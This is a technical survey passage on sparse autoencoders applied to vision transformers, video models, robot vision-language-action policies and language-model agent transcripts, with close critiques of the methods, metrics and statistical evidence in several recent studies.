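Stevens and colleagues test whether a network uses a latent, which an activation map doesn't show. They change the latent's value at chosen patches, decode the new code and add back the original reconstruction error, so the activation differs from the original only along that latent's direction. When they suppressed latents for sand or grass, a segmentation model stopped labeling those areas as sand or grass but kept its labels for the rest of the scene. The edit tests how a latent affects later computation, but not which part of the image activated it.

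### The patch where a latent is active and the patches that cause it

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP latent they label "Despair". In one picture it is most active on a patch of bare floor, but the evidence for it is a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Someone who looked only at that patch would try to explain the latent by the floor.

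Causal Feature Explanation starts from a latent's activation at one patch and estimates how much each patch of the input image contributed to it. Any attribution method can supply the estimates. The best of the four tested, AttnLRP, passes the activation backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at every step, with special rules for attention. These estimates form a second map, the latent's effective receptive field.

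An insertion test checks whether the map is right. It starts from a blank image, adds the original patches in order of estimated importance, and records the latent's activation after each addition. The score is the area under the curve of activation against the fraction of patches added. Suppose a latent turns on, at full strength, only when two particular patches are both visible. If the order begins with those two patches, the score is close to 1. In a random order, the later of the two appears two thirds of the way through on average, so the score is about 1/3.

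At every depth Han and colleagues tested, inserting patches in an order based on attribution restored a latent's activation faster than using an order based on where the latent was active. The gain was modest for latents whose activations already lay on the relevant object. The insertion test provides the causal evidence, since attribution alone is only an estimate. However, a few patches on a blank background are unlike the images the network was trained on, so the latent may respond to them differently than in a complete picture.

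The researchers inspected the first 100 latents at each layer by hand to find out how common displaced latents are. Before layer 9 they found few, all active only on the class token. At layer 22 of 24, about 14 of the 100 were displaced. Even if these 100 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 8% to 22%. But the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents tend to be the most general, so the rest of the dictionary may differ.

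Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a more systematic kind of displacement in DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents and measured which ones mattered most for recognizing each type of object. For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It turned off when they removed the animal from the picture, so it was not simply a background latent. They call such latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning that the object is present, but not at this patch.

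An "Elsewhere" latent has a large, continuous activation map, so it would score well on any measure of spatial smoothness, even though the map gives the wrong location for the object. Hundreds of other latents had no location in the image because they were active only in the registers, which are four extra positions, like the class token, in this study's version of DINOv2. These latents responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion.

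### Latents for rows and columns

Some latents encode a patch's position rather than its content. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving a vision transformer position information. Models with absolute position embeddings add a learned vector for each grid location at the input. Models with rotary embeddings instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by angles that depend on row and column.

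In four models of the absolute kind, SAEs with 3,840 latents contained about 20 that were specific to certain rows or columns. In the model the researchers studied most closely, 18 of the 20 each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands covered the grid in order. A classifier identified which of 196 locations a patch came from with 99.7% accuracy using the original activations. Accuracy fell to 22.9% when the researchers set the 20 latents to zero, but only to 99.1% when they set 20 random latents to zero.

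The network uses this information. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled the position latents' values among patches without changing the image, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. But the SAEs captured only part of the position information, since adding back the reconstruction error after zeroing the position latents raised the location classifier's accuracy to between 57% and 93%. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable latents in rotary models.

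A row latent, which has no counterpart in text, is active across all 14 patches of its row and turns off one or two rows down. Whether training favors such a latent depends on which neighboring patches the loss compares. A loss that pairs each patch with the one to its right rewards row latents for staying active across the row, regardless of the picture's content.

Position information becomes coarser in later layers. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues could decode a patch's exact location up to about layer 8 of 12, after which accuracy dropped sharply. By the last layers, the directions that encode location spanned only a two-dimensional plane, enough for rough horizontal and vertical coordinates. Three latents in their dictionary were active across the whole dataset and marked the left, right and bottom of the image.

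### Smooth variation within an image

Fel and colleagues found the three directions along which activations vary most across the patches of one picture, and displayed each patch's coordinates along them as amounts of red, green and blue. The colors changed gradually within objects and more abruptly at their outlines. The smoothness remained after they removed the directions that encode position, so position alone doesn't explain it.

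One paper suggests that each image patch's activation is a mixture of a few reference points, called archetypes, such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colors. In a preliminary test, weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image, each itself an average of patch activations, reconstructed the activations as well as the paper's sparse autoencoder did.

That comparison favors the archetypes because the researchers fitted them separately to each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images and only about eight latents per patch. The result shows that the patches of a single image occupy a small region of activation space, but many kinds of smooth variation would produce this, with or without archetypes. The colored maps are equally ambiguous, because the directions of greatest variation tend to form smooth patterns whenever nearby patches are correlated.

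Smooth variation of this kind can still cause the splitting described earlier for circles of activations. If fur changes gradually in color and angle across a rabbit's back, a single latent's activation map may have an edge where the picture has none.

### Making neighboring patches agree

There is more evidence for filling a gap in an image than in a token sequence, because a patch in the middle of an object has four immediate neighbors, while a token in the middle of a run has two. But smoothing that blurs the edges of a region also does more damage in images, because more of the region lies on its edge. An object of 8 × 8 patches has 28 on its border, or 44% of the total, while a run of 64 tokens has only two end tokens.

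In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) designed an SAE to address this conflict. They first checked that patch layout matters in DINOv2. A patch's neighbors explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image, so neighboring patches share more than what is common to the whole image.

Their Spatial-SAE gives patch $i$ two sparse codes, a smooth code $s_i$ and a local code $r_i$, which use separate parts of the dictionary. With $i \sim j$ meaning that two patches are within two steps of each other on the grid, training adds these two penalties to the usual loss, each with a weight:

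$$\sum_{i \sim j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand penalty penalizes differences between neighboring smooth codes. An interior patch has 12 neighbors by this definition, so if a latent is 1 throughout a region except for a 0 at one interior patch, that gap adds 12 to the penalty. The right-hand penalty is lower when local codes differ from their neighbors, and the constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep it nonnegative.

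The encoder uses attention to estimate a patch's smooth code from its neighbors alone, then computes the local code from what the smooth code leaves unexplained. The smooth code is a real prediction because it is computed without the patch itself, whereas the "predicted" part in Temporal Feature Analysis could draw on the current activation.

The researchers tested the method on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have labeled every region. For each type of region, they took the latent whose map matched it best and divided its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and extra patches, by that of a classifier trained on the raw activations. With TopK and 16 active latents, this ratio was 65.4% for the method and 57.5% for a standard SAE.

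Codes also followed the labeled regions more closely, with region coherence rising from 15.5 to 25.9. This measure compares pairs of patches from the same region with pairs from different regions the same distance apart, so the score does not simply reflect that patches in the same region are closer together.

The price was a fall in variance explained from 70.4% to 52.4%. Mencattini and colleagues also varied the number of active latents, which makes it possible to compare SAEs with similar reconstruction quality:

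| SAE with TopK | Active latents per patch | Variance explained | Fit of the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Standard | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3% |

At about 61% of variance explained, the Spatial-SAE fits regions three points better than the standard SAE but uses eight times as many latents. At about 70%, it has no advantage and uses 16 times as many. It combines better region maps with much worse reconstruction, a combination the standard SAE did not reach at any budget. Its usefulness depends on whether the lost detail matters.

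It mostly loses fine detail. The standard SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change fastest. Mencattini and colleagues describe the fast-changing part as containing no concepts. But the 50 latents that Fel and colleagues found most important for segmenting images were all active along the borders of objects. Border latents change quickly across the grid, and a test that rewards covering whole regions would not detect their loss.

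Most of the improvement came from the penalties used in training rather than from access to neighboring patches. With an encoder that reads only one patch at a time, adding the penalties typically raised the fit by 6.5 points. Letting the smooth code also read neighboring patches typically added another 2.0. A version with no separate local code, which applied the smoothness penalty at the same strength to one undivided code, scored 6.1 points lower on average.

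The Spatial-SAE recovered the known features of artificial data better than a standard SAE in all 300 comparisons with TopK and in about 85% of those with the L1 penalty. The data contained one set of smooth patches and one set of small local spots, which closely match the method's two codes, although the researchers did not generate the data from the method's own probability model. The test shows that the method works when images have the structure it assumes.

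### Flicker between frames

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* extends the contrastive loss of Temporal SAEs to video. The researchers used DINOv2, which processes every frame as a separate image, and VideoMAE, which learned from video and processes several frames together. The clips came from Something-Something v2, which shows hands doing things like pushing an object off a table, and Kinetics-400, which has more varied scenes and more camera movement.

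All the SAEs had 6,144 latents and 64 active per patch. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the pairs whose codes should be similar:

- The temporal version pairs each patch with the same grid location in the next frame.
- The separate version adds a second loss that pairs each patch with its horizontal neighbor.
- The raster version reads each frame row by row, joins the frames end to end, and pairs each patch with the next one in this sequence.

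They also combined the first two with a nested dictionary, split 20:80 as in Temporal SAEs. The table shows their main results for DINOv2 on Something-Something. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier at naming the action, out of 174 possibilities:

| Code | Variance explained | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
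| – running average, weight 0.3 on the new frame | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| – running average, weight 0.5 | – | 0.210 | 7.8% |
| – latents chosen from two frames together | – | 0.150 | 8.2% |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Nested temporal | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Nested separate | 0.310 | 0.358 | 19.7% |
| Nested temporal, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

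The standard SAE lowers autocorrelation by 36%, while the best variant raises it above that of the raw activations. However, that variant explains less than two-thirds of the variance that the standard SAE explains. Strengthening the contrastive loss steadily raises autocorrelation and lowers explained variance, so a user can choose the balance between them.

The 36% fall is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears, because it compares dense values with sparse ones. For example, if a normally distributed signal has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.435, and a latent turns on exactly when the signal is in its top 1%, which is about how often the average latent here is active, the latent's on-off pattern has an autocorrelation of only about 0.09, even though the latent detects the event with perfect consistency.

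### Smoothing, pairing and the random decoder

The researchers say that smoothing a standard SAE's codes afterward improves their coherence by construction, at a heavy cost in accuracy. Their results do not support the claim about coherence. One of the three smoothed versions scores barely higher on coherence than the standard SAE (0.280 against 0.277), and the other two score well below it.

The values also seem inconsistent with how averaging works. A running average that gives the new frame a weight of 0.3 turns even pure noise into a series with an autocorrelation of 0.7. Estimates from 16-frame clips are lower, but probably not as low as 0.28. Smoothing also should not change a latent's average over a clip much, so if the classifier used these averages, it is unclear why accuracy fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. The smoothed rows may have been calculated differently from the others. Until someone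 repeats the comparison, they are not evidence that a learned loss is better than simple smoothing. Simple smoothing helped to identify subjects in the text experiments of Luo and colleagues.

At these settings, pairing patches across frames gave no clear advantage over pairing them within a frame. The raster SAE's autocorrelation (0.306) is slightly higher than the temporal version's (0.299), even though the raster SAE had almost no training on how patches change over time. A clip of 16 frames with 256 patches each has 4,095 adjacent pairs in raster order, and only 15 of them connect two frames, each linking the bottom right corner of one frame to the top left corner of the next.

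The nested versions improved autocorrelation much more, but they also replaced TopK with BatchTopK, which avoids the flicker caused by competition within a patch. Some of the rise from 0.299 to 0.360 could therefore come from that change. Training a nested BatchTopK SAE without the contrastive loss would separate the two effects.

Action accuracy is a poor measure of dictionary quality. In one SAE, the decoder directions were fixed at their random starting values and only the encoder was trained. It reconstructed clip averages much worse than an SAE with a learned decoder, explaining 0.578 of the variance instead of 0.910, but its action accuracy was almost the same, at 19.6% against 19.7%. A dictionary with arbitrary directions can evidently still support the classifier, so a gain of one or two points from contrastive training is not evidence of more meaningful directions.

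The same caution applies to a search task that used short descriptions to find matching clips. With DINOv2, the right kind of clip came first 4.6% of the time for raw activations, 13.0% for the standard SAE and 13.1% for the temporal one. With VideoMAE, the contrastive SAE did slightly worse than the standard one, at 25.1% against 25.6%. Nearly all of the improvement over raw activations came from using a sparse code. Little of it remained when the researchers instead used the SAE's reconstruction, which has as many coordinates as the raw activation.

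In another experiment, they set the latents with the largest classifier weights to zero. Zeroing ten latents in the temporal SAE cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. They interpret this as a sign that contrastive training concentrates information in a few latents, but accuracy was higher, at 16.1%, after zeroing 100. Zeroing a few heavily weighted latents can unbalance a classifier even if other latents contain the same information. Retraining the classifier each time would show how much information was lost.

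### Gradual selection instead of TopK

If flicker comes from latents falling just below a sharp cutoff, a gradual selection rule might prevent it. The researchers tried sparsemax and entmax, two functions that produce exact zeros but change smoothly with their inputs. At first, almost all of the code went to a single latent. After they adjusted sparsemax to spread the code more widely, an average of about 20 latents were active and action accuracy was 19.8%.

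Reconstruction remained very poor, with variance explained at −0.32, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. A TopK SAE with the same contrastive loss reached 0.309. These results do not establish whether gradual selection reduces flicker, since a steady code is of little use if it doesn't describe the activations. They do show that replacing TopK takes more than changing one function.

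### When the camera or the object moves

The temporal loss pairs patches at the same grid location in consecutive frames. This is appropriate only where nothing moves far, since motion can shift the same part of the scene to a different grid location in the next frame. Text doesn't have this problem because the next token is always at the next position.

A DINOv2 patch is one sixteenth of the image's width, so a camera turn that shifts the image by that much between sampled frames moves everything by one patch. An object of 8 × 8 patches still covers 56 of its 64 original locations after the shift, but a one-patch object leaves its location entirely, and the loss pushes its code to resemble that of the background that replaced it. Camera movement therefore does the most harm to the codes of small objects and borders. A moving hand causes the same problem even if the camera is still, and the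 actions in Something-Something depend on hands.

The results on Kinetics-400 fit this explanation. The classifier's accuracy was 33.3% with raw DINOv2 activations, 28.3% with a standard SAE and 30.5% with the temporal SAE, so contrastive training recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The researchers think camera movement is the most likely reason, but they did not test this by comparing clips with and without it. They mention that optical flow, which estimates where each part of a picture moves, could be used to choose better pairs, but the SAE would then depend on a second model.

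The contrastive loss favors latents that encode position, as it does in text. A latent for the left side of the image has nearly the same value at a given location in every frame, whatever the video shows. DINOv2 still encodes coarse position in the final layer that the researchers used, so some of the steadier latents could be encoding location instead of objects. Training pairs that followed moving objects from frame to frame would weaken this effect.

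Contrastive training made little difference to action accuracy with VideoMAE, perhaps because that network already combines information across frames. One common quality score measures how similar a latent's most activating clips are to one another. This score cannot be used to compare VideoMAE with DINOv2, because it depends on how similarity is measured. VideoMAE's latents scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 when similarity was measured with each network's own activations, but both scored about 0.68 when it was measured with CLIP. The contrastive SAEs scored about the same as the standard ones under CLIP, so by this measure their steadier latents were no easier to interpret.

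### State changes in V-JEPA 2

Unlike a lasting feature, a state change, such as an onion being cut, is defined by the moment when something changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) looked for such moments in V-JEPA 2, a video network that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a clip. The study used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos from head-mounted and other wearable cameras. An object changes state in half of the clips, and annotators had marked the frame where the change begins.

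The SAE was an ordinary TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active at each of a clip's 8,192 positions. About 1,162 different latents appeared in each clip, each active at about 226 positions on average. If the latents at each position were independent of those at other positions and all latents were equally common, nearly the whole dictionary would appear in every clip. The number of latents per clip was 1,591 in the first round of training and fell as training continued, although nothing in the loss rewarded reusing latents within a clip.

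A linear classifier on the SAE's codes ranked a clip with a state change above a clip without one 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. This is a single result, and the 2,000 test clips came from only 60 videos. Clips from the same video resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 2,000 independent clips. The two classifiers were also trained differently, and the one on the SAE's codes had 16 times as many inputs.

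Tjitrahardja then ranked latents by how much more active they were near the start of the change than in the rest of the clip. Five clips per latent were enough to suggest descriptions for five of the top ten, but the other five remained ambiguous. The clearest latent was active when a hand moved an object or shifted its grip on it.

The time of a latent's peak was almost unrelated to the time of the change. The largest absolute correlation for any latent was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks. Tjitrahardja takes this as a sign that the latents respond to what is visible rather than to a fixed time in the clip. But a latent that always peaked halfway through would also have a correlation near zero, because its peak would not move when the change came earlier or later. Since the changes began near the middle of the clips on average, such a latent could also rank high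 for activity near the change. Repeating the ranking with the marked times shuffled between clips would reveal latents of this kind.

The study did not test an SAE that reads several positions. A position-wise SAE may have less trouble with movement in V-JEPA 2 than in DINOv2, because each V-JEPA 2 position covers two frames and attention adds information from the rest of the clip. A single activation can therefore represent a hand closing around a cup, and a latent for that movement does not need the activations from earlier or later frames.

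## Agent and robot trajectories

A trajectory, or episode, is one attempt at a task by a robot or a software agent. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA processes a new image at each step, so an episode yields a long series of activations, much as a video does.

In a robot trajectory, later images depend on what the network did earlier, which is not true of recorded video. If a robot closes its gripper too early, the images that follow will show an empty gripper. A latent that is active late in a failed episode may therefore reflect the consequences of a mistake instead of its cause.

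Many steps in a trajectory are nearly identical. A robot that acts 20 times a second sees almost the same image from one step to the next, and a robot that gets stuck may see it for hundreds of steps. Each episode has only one outcome, however many steps it has, and that outcome becomes clear only at the end. Failed episodes often run until a time limit while successful ones stop early, so the number of steps so far can predict the outcome.

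### Effective sample size

Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of a quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ from $n$ steps, and the correlation between two steps $k$ apart is $\rho^k$. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho^k\Big] \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $m$ independent steps it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

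$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, 10,000 steps are worth about 256 independent ones, or one for every 39 steps.

The formula assumes that the correlation fades to zero. If it instead levels off at 0.1 within an episode, the variance never falls below $0.1\,\sigma^2$, so an episode of any length is equivalent to at most ten independent steps. Cagnetta and Acevedo found plateaus of this kind in text.

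The effective sample size also differs between features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used 273,465 steps from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. At a correlation of 0.95, these would be equivalent to about 7,000 independent steps. But they came from 1,693 episodes, so a property that stays fixed within each episode has at most 1,693 independent values. LIBERO has about 20 visual environments, so a property of the environment has about 20 independent values.

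These numbers are only a guide for dictionary learning, because an SAE learns directions rather than an average. One clean activation that contains a single feature gives that feature's direction exactly, but even a thousand independent activations cannot separate two features that always occur together at equal strength. Training an SAE requires activations in which each feature appears in varied combinations with others, and nearly identical steps add little variety.

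Components that stay constant within an episode add to the loss, which encourages the SAE to learn latents for particular episodes. If an episode has its own constant component, such as an unusual arrangement of objects, a latent for that component lowers the error at every step. A dictionary of 2,048 latents trained on 1,693 episodes is large enough to give each episode its own latent.

### Splitting by episode

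A random split of steps into training and test data hides this problem. If 80% of the steps go into training, a test step has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbors in the training data. Suppose there are ten episodes, five of them failures, and the dictionary has one latent per episode. A classifier can learn which latents belong to failures and classify every test step correctly, yet do no better than chance on a new episode.

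All steps of an episode must therefore go on the same side of the split. A claim about new tasks requires holding out whole tasks. The SAE's training data should follow the same split, because a dictionary trained on the test episodes may contain latents for those episodes even if their outcomes were not used in training.

### Memorized latents and lasting ones

Swann and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, after averaging the activations of all tokens at each step into one vector. They used a classifier trained on 30 hand-labeled examples to label latents as "general" or "memorized". In the individual layers they report, it labeled 98.4% of latents as memorized for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, 94.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the more varied real-world recordings of DROID, and 99.5% for OpenVLA.

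A few latents clearly generalized. In three different tasks, strengthening a latent for the moment before a grasp made the robot hover above the object without picking it up. Strengthening a latent for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the goal.

The share of memorized latents is harder to interpret, because the classifier partly confuses lasting with memorized. For LIBERO, the log-odds that a latent is general are

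$$-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell,$$

where $o$ is how often the latent turns on in an episode where it is active, $c$ is the fraction of episodes where it is active, $a$ is its typical peak value, and $\ell$ is the average length of its runs as a fraction of the episode. Take a latent that is on throughout every episode, with a peak of 0.5. It is as widespread as a latent can be, but its probability of being general is only 0.35. If it turned off briefly in the middle of each episode, the probability would rise to 0.81. So the classifier can reward flicker, and some of the "memorized" latents may stand for lasting properties that many episodes share. Reporting the fraction of episodes separately would show how many.

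Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, adapted this approach to compare VLAs with world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They trained SAEs on seven policies (the networks that control the robot) and classified the latents as memorized, reactive or predictive. Reactive latents respond to the current situation in many episodes, and predictive latents carry information about later states or actions. LingBot-VA, a world action model that predicts the future before acting, had the largest share of predictive latents, at 53% on LIBERO in its activations for future images. The share in the VLAs was about 1% or less.

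The memorized shares varied widely with the data:

| Study | Policy and activations | LIBERO | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$, one layer | 98.4% | 94.9% (DROID) |
| Mai and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$, current images | 64.1% | 95.5% (RoboTwin) |
| Mai and colleagues | LingBot-VA, current images | 10.3% | 70.3% (RoboTwin) |
| Mai and colleagues | LingBot-VA, future images | 5.0% | 62.7% (RoboTwin) |

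The two studies report very different figures for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, but they used different layers and classifiers. LingBot-VA's low figures on LIBERO come from only ten tasks, compared with 50 on RoboTwin. On LIBERO, its average latent was active in 93% of episodes and at 63% of steps. A latent active this often can hardly be specific to one episode, but it is also not very sparse.

The predictive label relies partly on whether a latent's direction resembles later activations, which is true of any lasting feature. In a check on one model, shuffling the later activations lowered this resemblance, but reversing time barely changed it, so the score does not distinguish the future from the past. Long runs also count toward "predictive" in this classifier, whereas they count toward "memorized" in the one by Swann and colleagues. The classifier also uses the probability that an active latent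 stays active, which by definition cannot exceed one but averages 23 to 40 for some models.

Mai and colleagues held out whole tasks when they predicted success from statistics of the latents. Including the predictive latents raised AUC by 0.06 for future activations and 0.11 for action activations, but lowered it by 0.03 for current ones. So some of the information carried over to new tasks, but not consistently.

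### MIND

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) argues that the high share of memorized latents comes from averaging over tokens and from naming latents by inspection. In $\pi_{0.5}$, a step has about 790 tokens, most of them image patches, so averaging gives each token a weight of about 1/790. The paper's method, MIND, encodes every token separately and treats the token's position as part of the latent's meaning. At an image patch, an active latent may indicate the object shown there, while at a position where the policy outputs its next action, it may indicate that the gripper is about to close.

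MIND names latents from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped", which the simulator labels automatically. A latent gets a concept's name if the concept is true at 90% or more of the places where the latent fires, and the latent fires at 5% or more of the places where the concept is true. The name then has to meet the same thresholds on new episodes. The latent must fire in at least five of these episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one.

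For OpenVLA, the researchers trained each dictionary on even-numbered frames and chose names using odd-numbered frames from the same episodes. The evidence of generalization therefore comes from a later test on new starting arrangements and an entirely new task, not from the naming step. At the new arrangements, 15 to 31 latents per dictionary kept names for upcoming movements and 13 to 28 kept names for the state of the scene, while no individual neurons kept either kind of name.

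This is the best evidence among the robot studies that some latents generalize. It is still consistent with the claim that most latents are memorized, because at most 59 of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary passed, although others may represent general properties that are not on the list. Applying the naming test to SAEs trained on averaged activations would show how much the averaging matters.

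Even a latent that passes may be inactive at 95% of the places where its concept is true. To compensate, MIND's failure monitor uses running averages of each named latent over 4, 16 and 64 frames and a measure of how often the latent switches. Without these features, the monitor's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one set of tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another, so combining steps helped even though the SAE encodes each token separately.

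With the memory, the monitor did about as well as one that used the full activations. Results on a physical robot were inconclusive. For a task with a pot and a stove, the researchers trained a dictionary on 1.73 million activations but had only 19 outcomes, and the uncertainty range for the monitor's performance included chance.

Even when a latent's name generalizes, it also may not describe the latent's effect on the robot. In OpenVLA, holding a latent at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. But in $\pi_{0.5}$, doing the same to a latent named for one direction of movement lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

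### Success and failure in 500 rollouts

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They averaged an early layer's activations over the image tokens and trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and $K = 64$ on these averages. A classifier then predicted the outcome from each latent's average over the last 40 steps.

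A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover, so the researchers restored saved simulator states from failed runs and ran the policy four times from each, with some randomness. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state where every attempt failed, both from that state and from all later tested ones. At one alarm threshold, the classifier flagged 55% of failures before that point, typically 160 steps ahead, and gave false alarms on 25% of successes. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 33% of failures, typically 70 steps ahead, and gave false alarms on 14% of successes.

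The classifier was tested on 95 separate episodes, but the SAE was trained on all 500. The same ten tasks also appear in training and testing, which is a larger concern because their success rates range from 12% to 80%. Ranking the 500 runs only by their task's success rate gives an AUC of 0.70. The classifier scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the point of no return, so its early warnings may mostly reflect which task the robot is doing. Comparing successes and failures within each task would test this.

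The same problem affects individual latents. The paper ranks latents by the success rate of the 30 runs that activated each one most strongly. For six of the ten latents it lists, all 30 runs came from a single task. For three of those six, the task was putting two moka pots on a stove, and 29 of the 30 runs failed. But 88% of all runs at that task failed, so about 26 failures in 30 would be expected anyway, and these three were picked from 2,048 latents for their high failure rates.

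Latent 480 is a better candidate for a general sign of failure, since its 30 runs came from four tasks and 29 of the runs failed. In two tasks it was active when the robot stalled near a moka pot, and in another when the robot held a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning may depend on the task.

A fifth robot study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang), applied SAEs and other methods to three policies over more than 25,000 episodes and found that vision dominates. If so, many latents could plausibly follow particular scenes.

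### Transcripts of language model agents

Very little work seems to apply SAEs to language model agents that call tools. The clearest example is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. The agents use tools to inspect the board, send messages and submit orders, and a transcript is about 50,000 tokens long.

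The researchers ran the agent's transcripts through another model, Gemma 3, in overlapping chunks of 1,024 tokens. They encoded Gemma 3's activations, not the agent's own, with an existing SAE of about 262,000 latents. They kept only latents active on the agent's own words, leaving out tool responses, and summarized each latent over the whole transcript, for example by its maximum or average. They then looked for latents that became more or less common as the agent's training went on.

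Many latents were uninformative on their own, so a language model grouped latents with similar descriptions. The groups revealed, for example, changes in how often the agent corrected itself mid-thought or posed as Napoleon. In an automated test, 26 of 29 groups helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. In tests with people, though, only some of the descriptions were useful, and some that had seemed interesting were not.

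The main analysis used 900 transcripts from 25 stages of a single training run, so it can show how behavior changed in that run but not whether another run would change in the same way.

In their prompt-injection study, Luo and colleagues also used a separate model to read an agent's transcripts. In both studies, the latents describe what a reader can find in the transcript, which may differ from what the agent represented.

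### Choosing a timescale

The best unit to encode depends on the question, and it is often smaller than the unit that counts as independent evidence:

| Question | Unit to encode | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which object or movement does the policy represent now? | Token, with its position | Episodes |
| Is this attempt starting to fail? | Step, combined with recent steps | Episodes of the same task |
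| What is a chatbot doing in this reply? | Turn | Conversations |
| How did training change an agent's behavior? | Whole episode | Training runs |

Averaging over a step can hide what happens at a few action tokens, and averaging over an episode hides when a failure began. Turn-averaged SAEs are an option for replies in a conversation. But when an agent calls tools, one turn may combine its reasoning with a long web page it did not write. Encoding the two separately would keep the page from dominating the average.

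Training neighboring steps to share latents could make memorization worse. The contrastive loss of Temporal SAEs rewards latents that stay on within one sequence and off in others, including latents that each memorize a single episode. Pairing steps from different episodes at the same stage of a task, such as two grasps in different scenes, would instead reward latents that represent the stage. This pairing requires stage labels, which simulators can supply but most agent transcripts lack.
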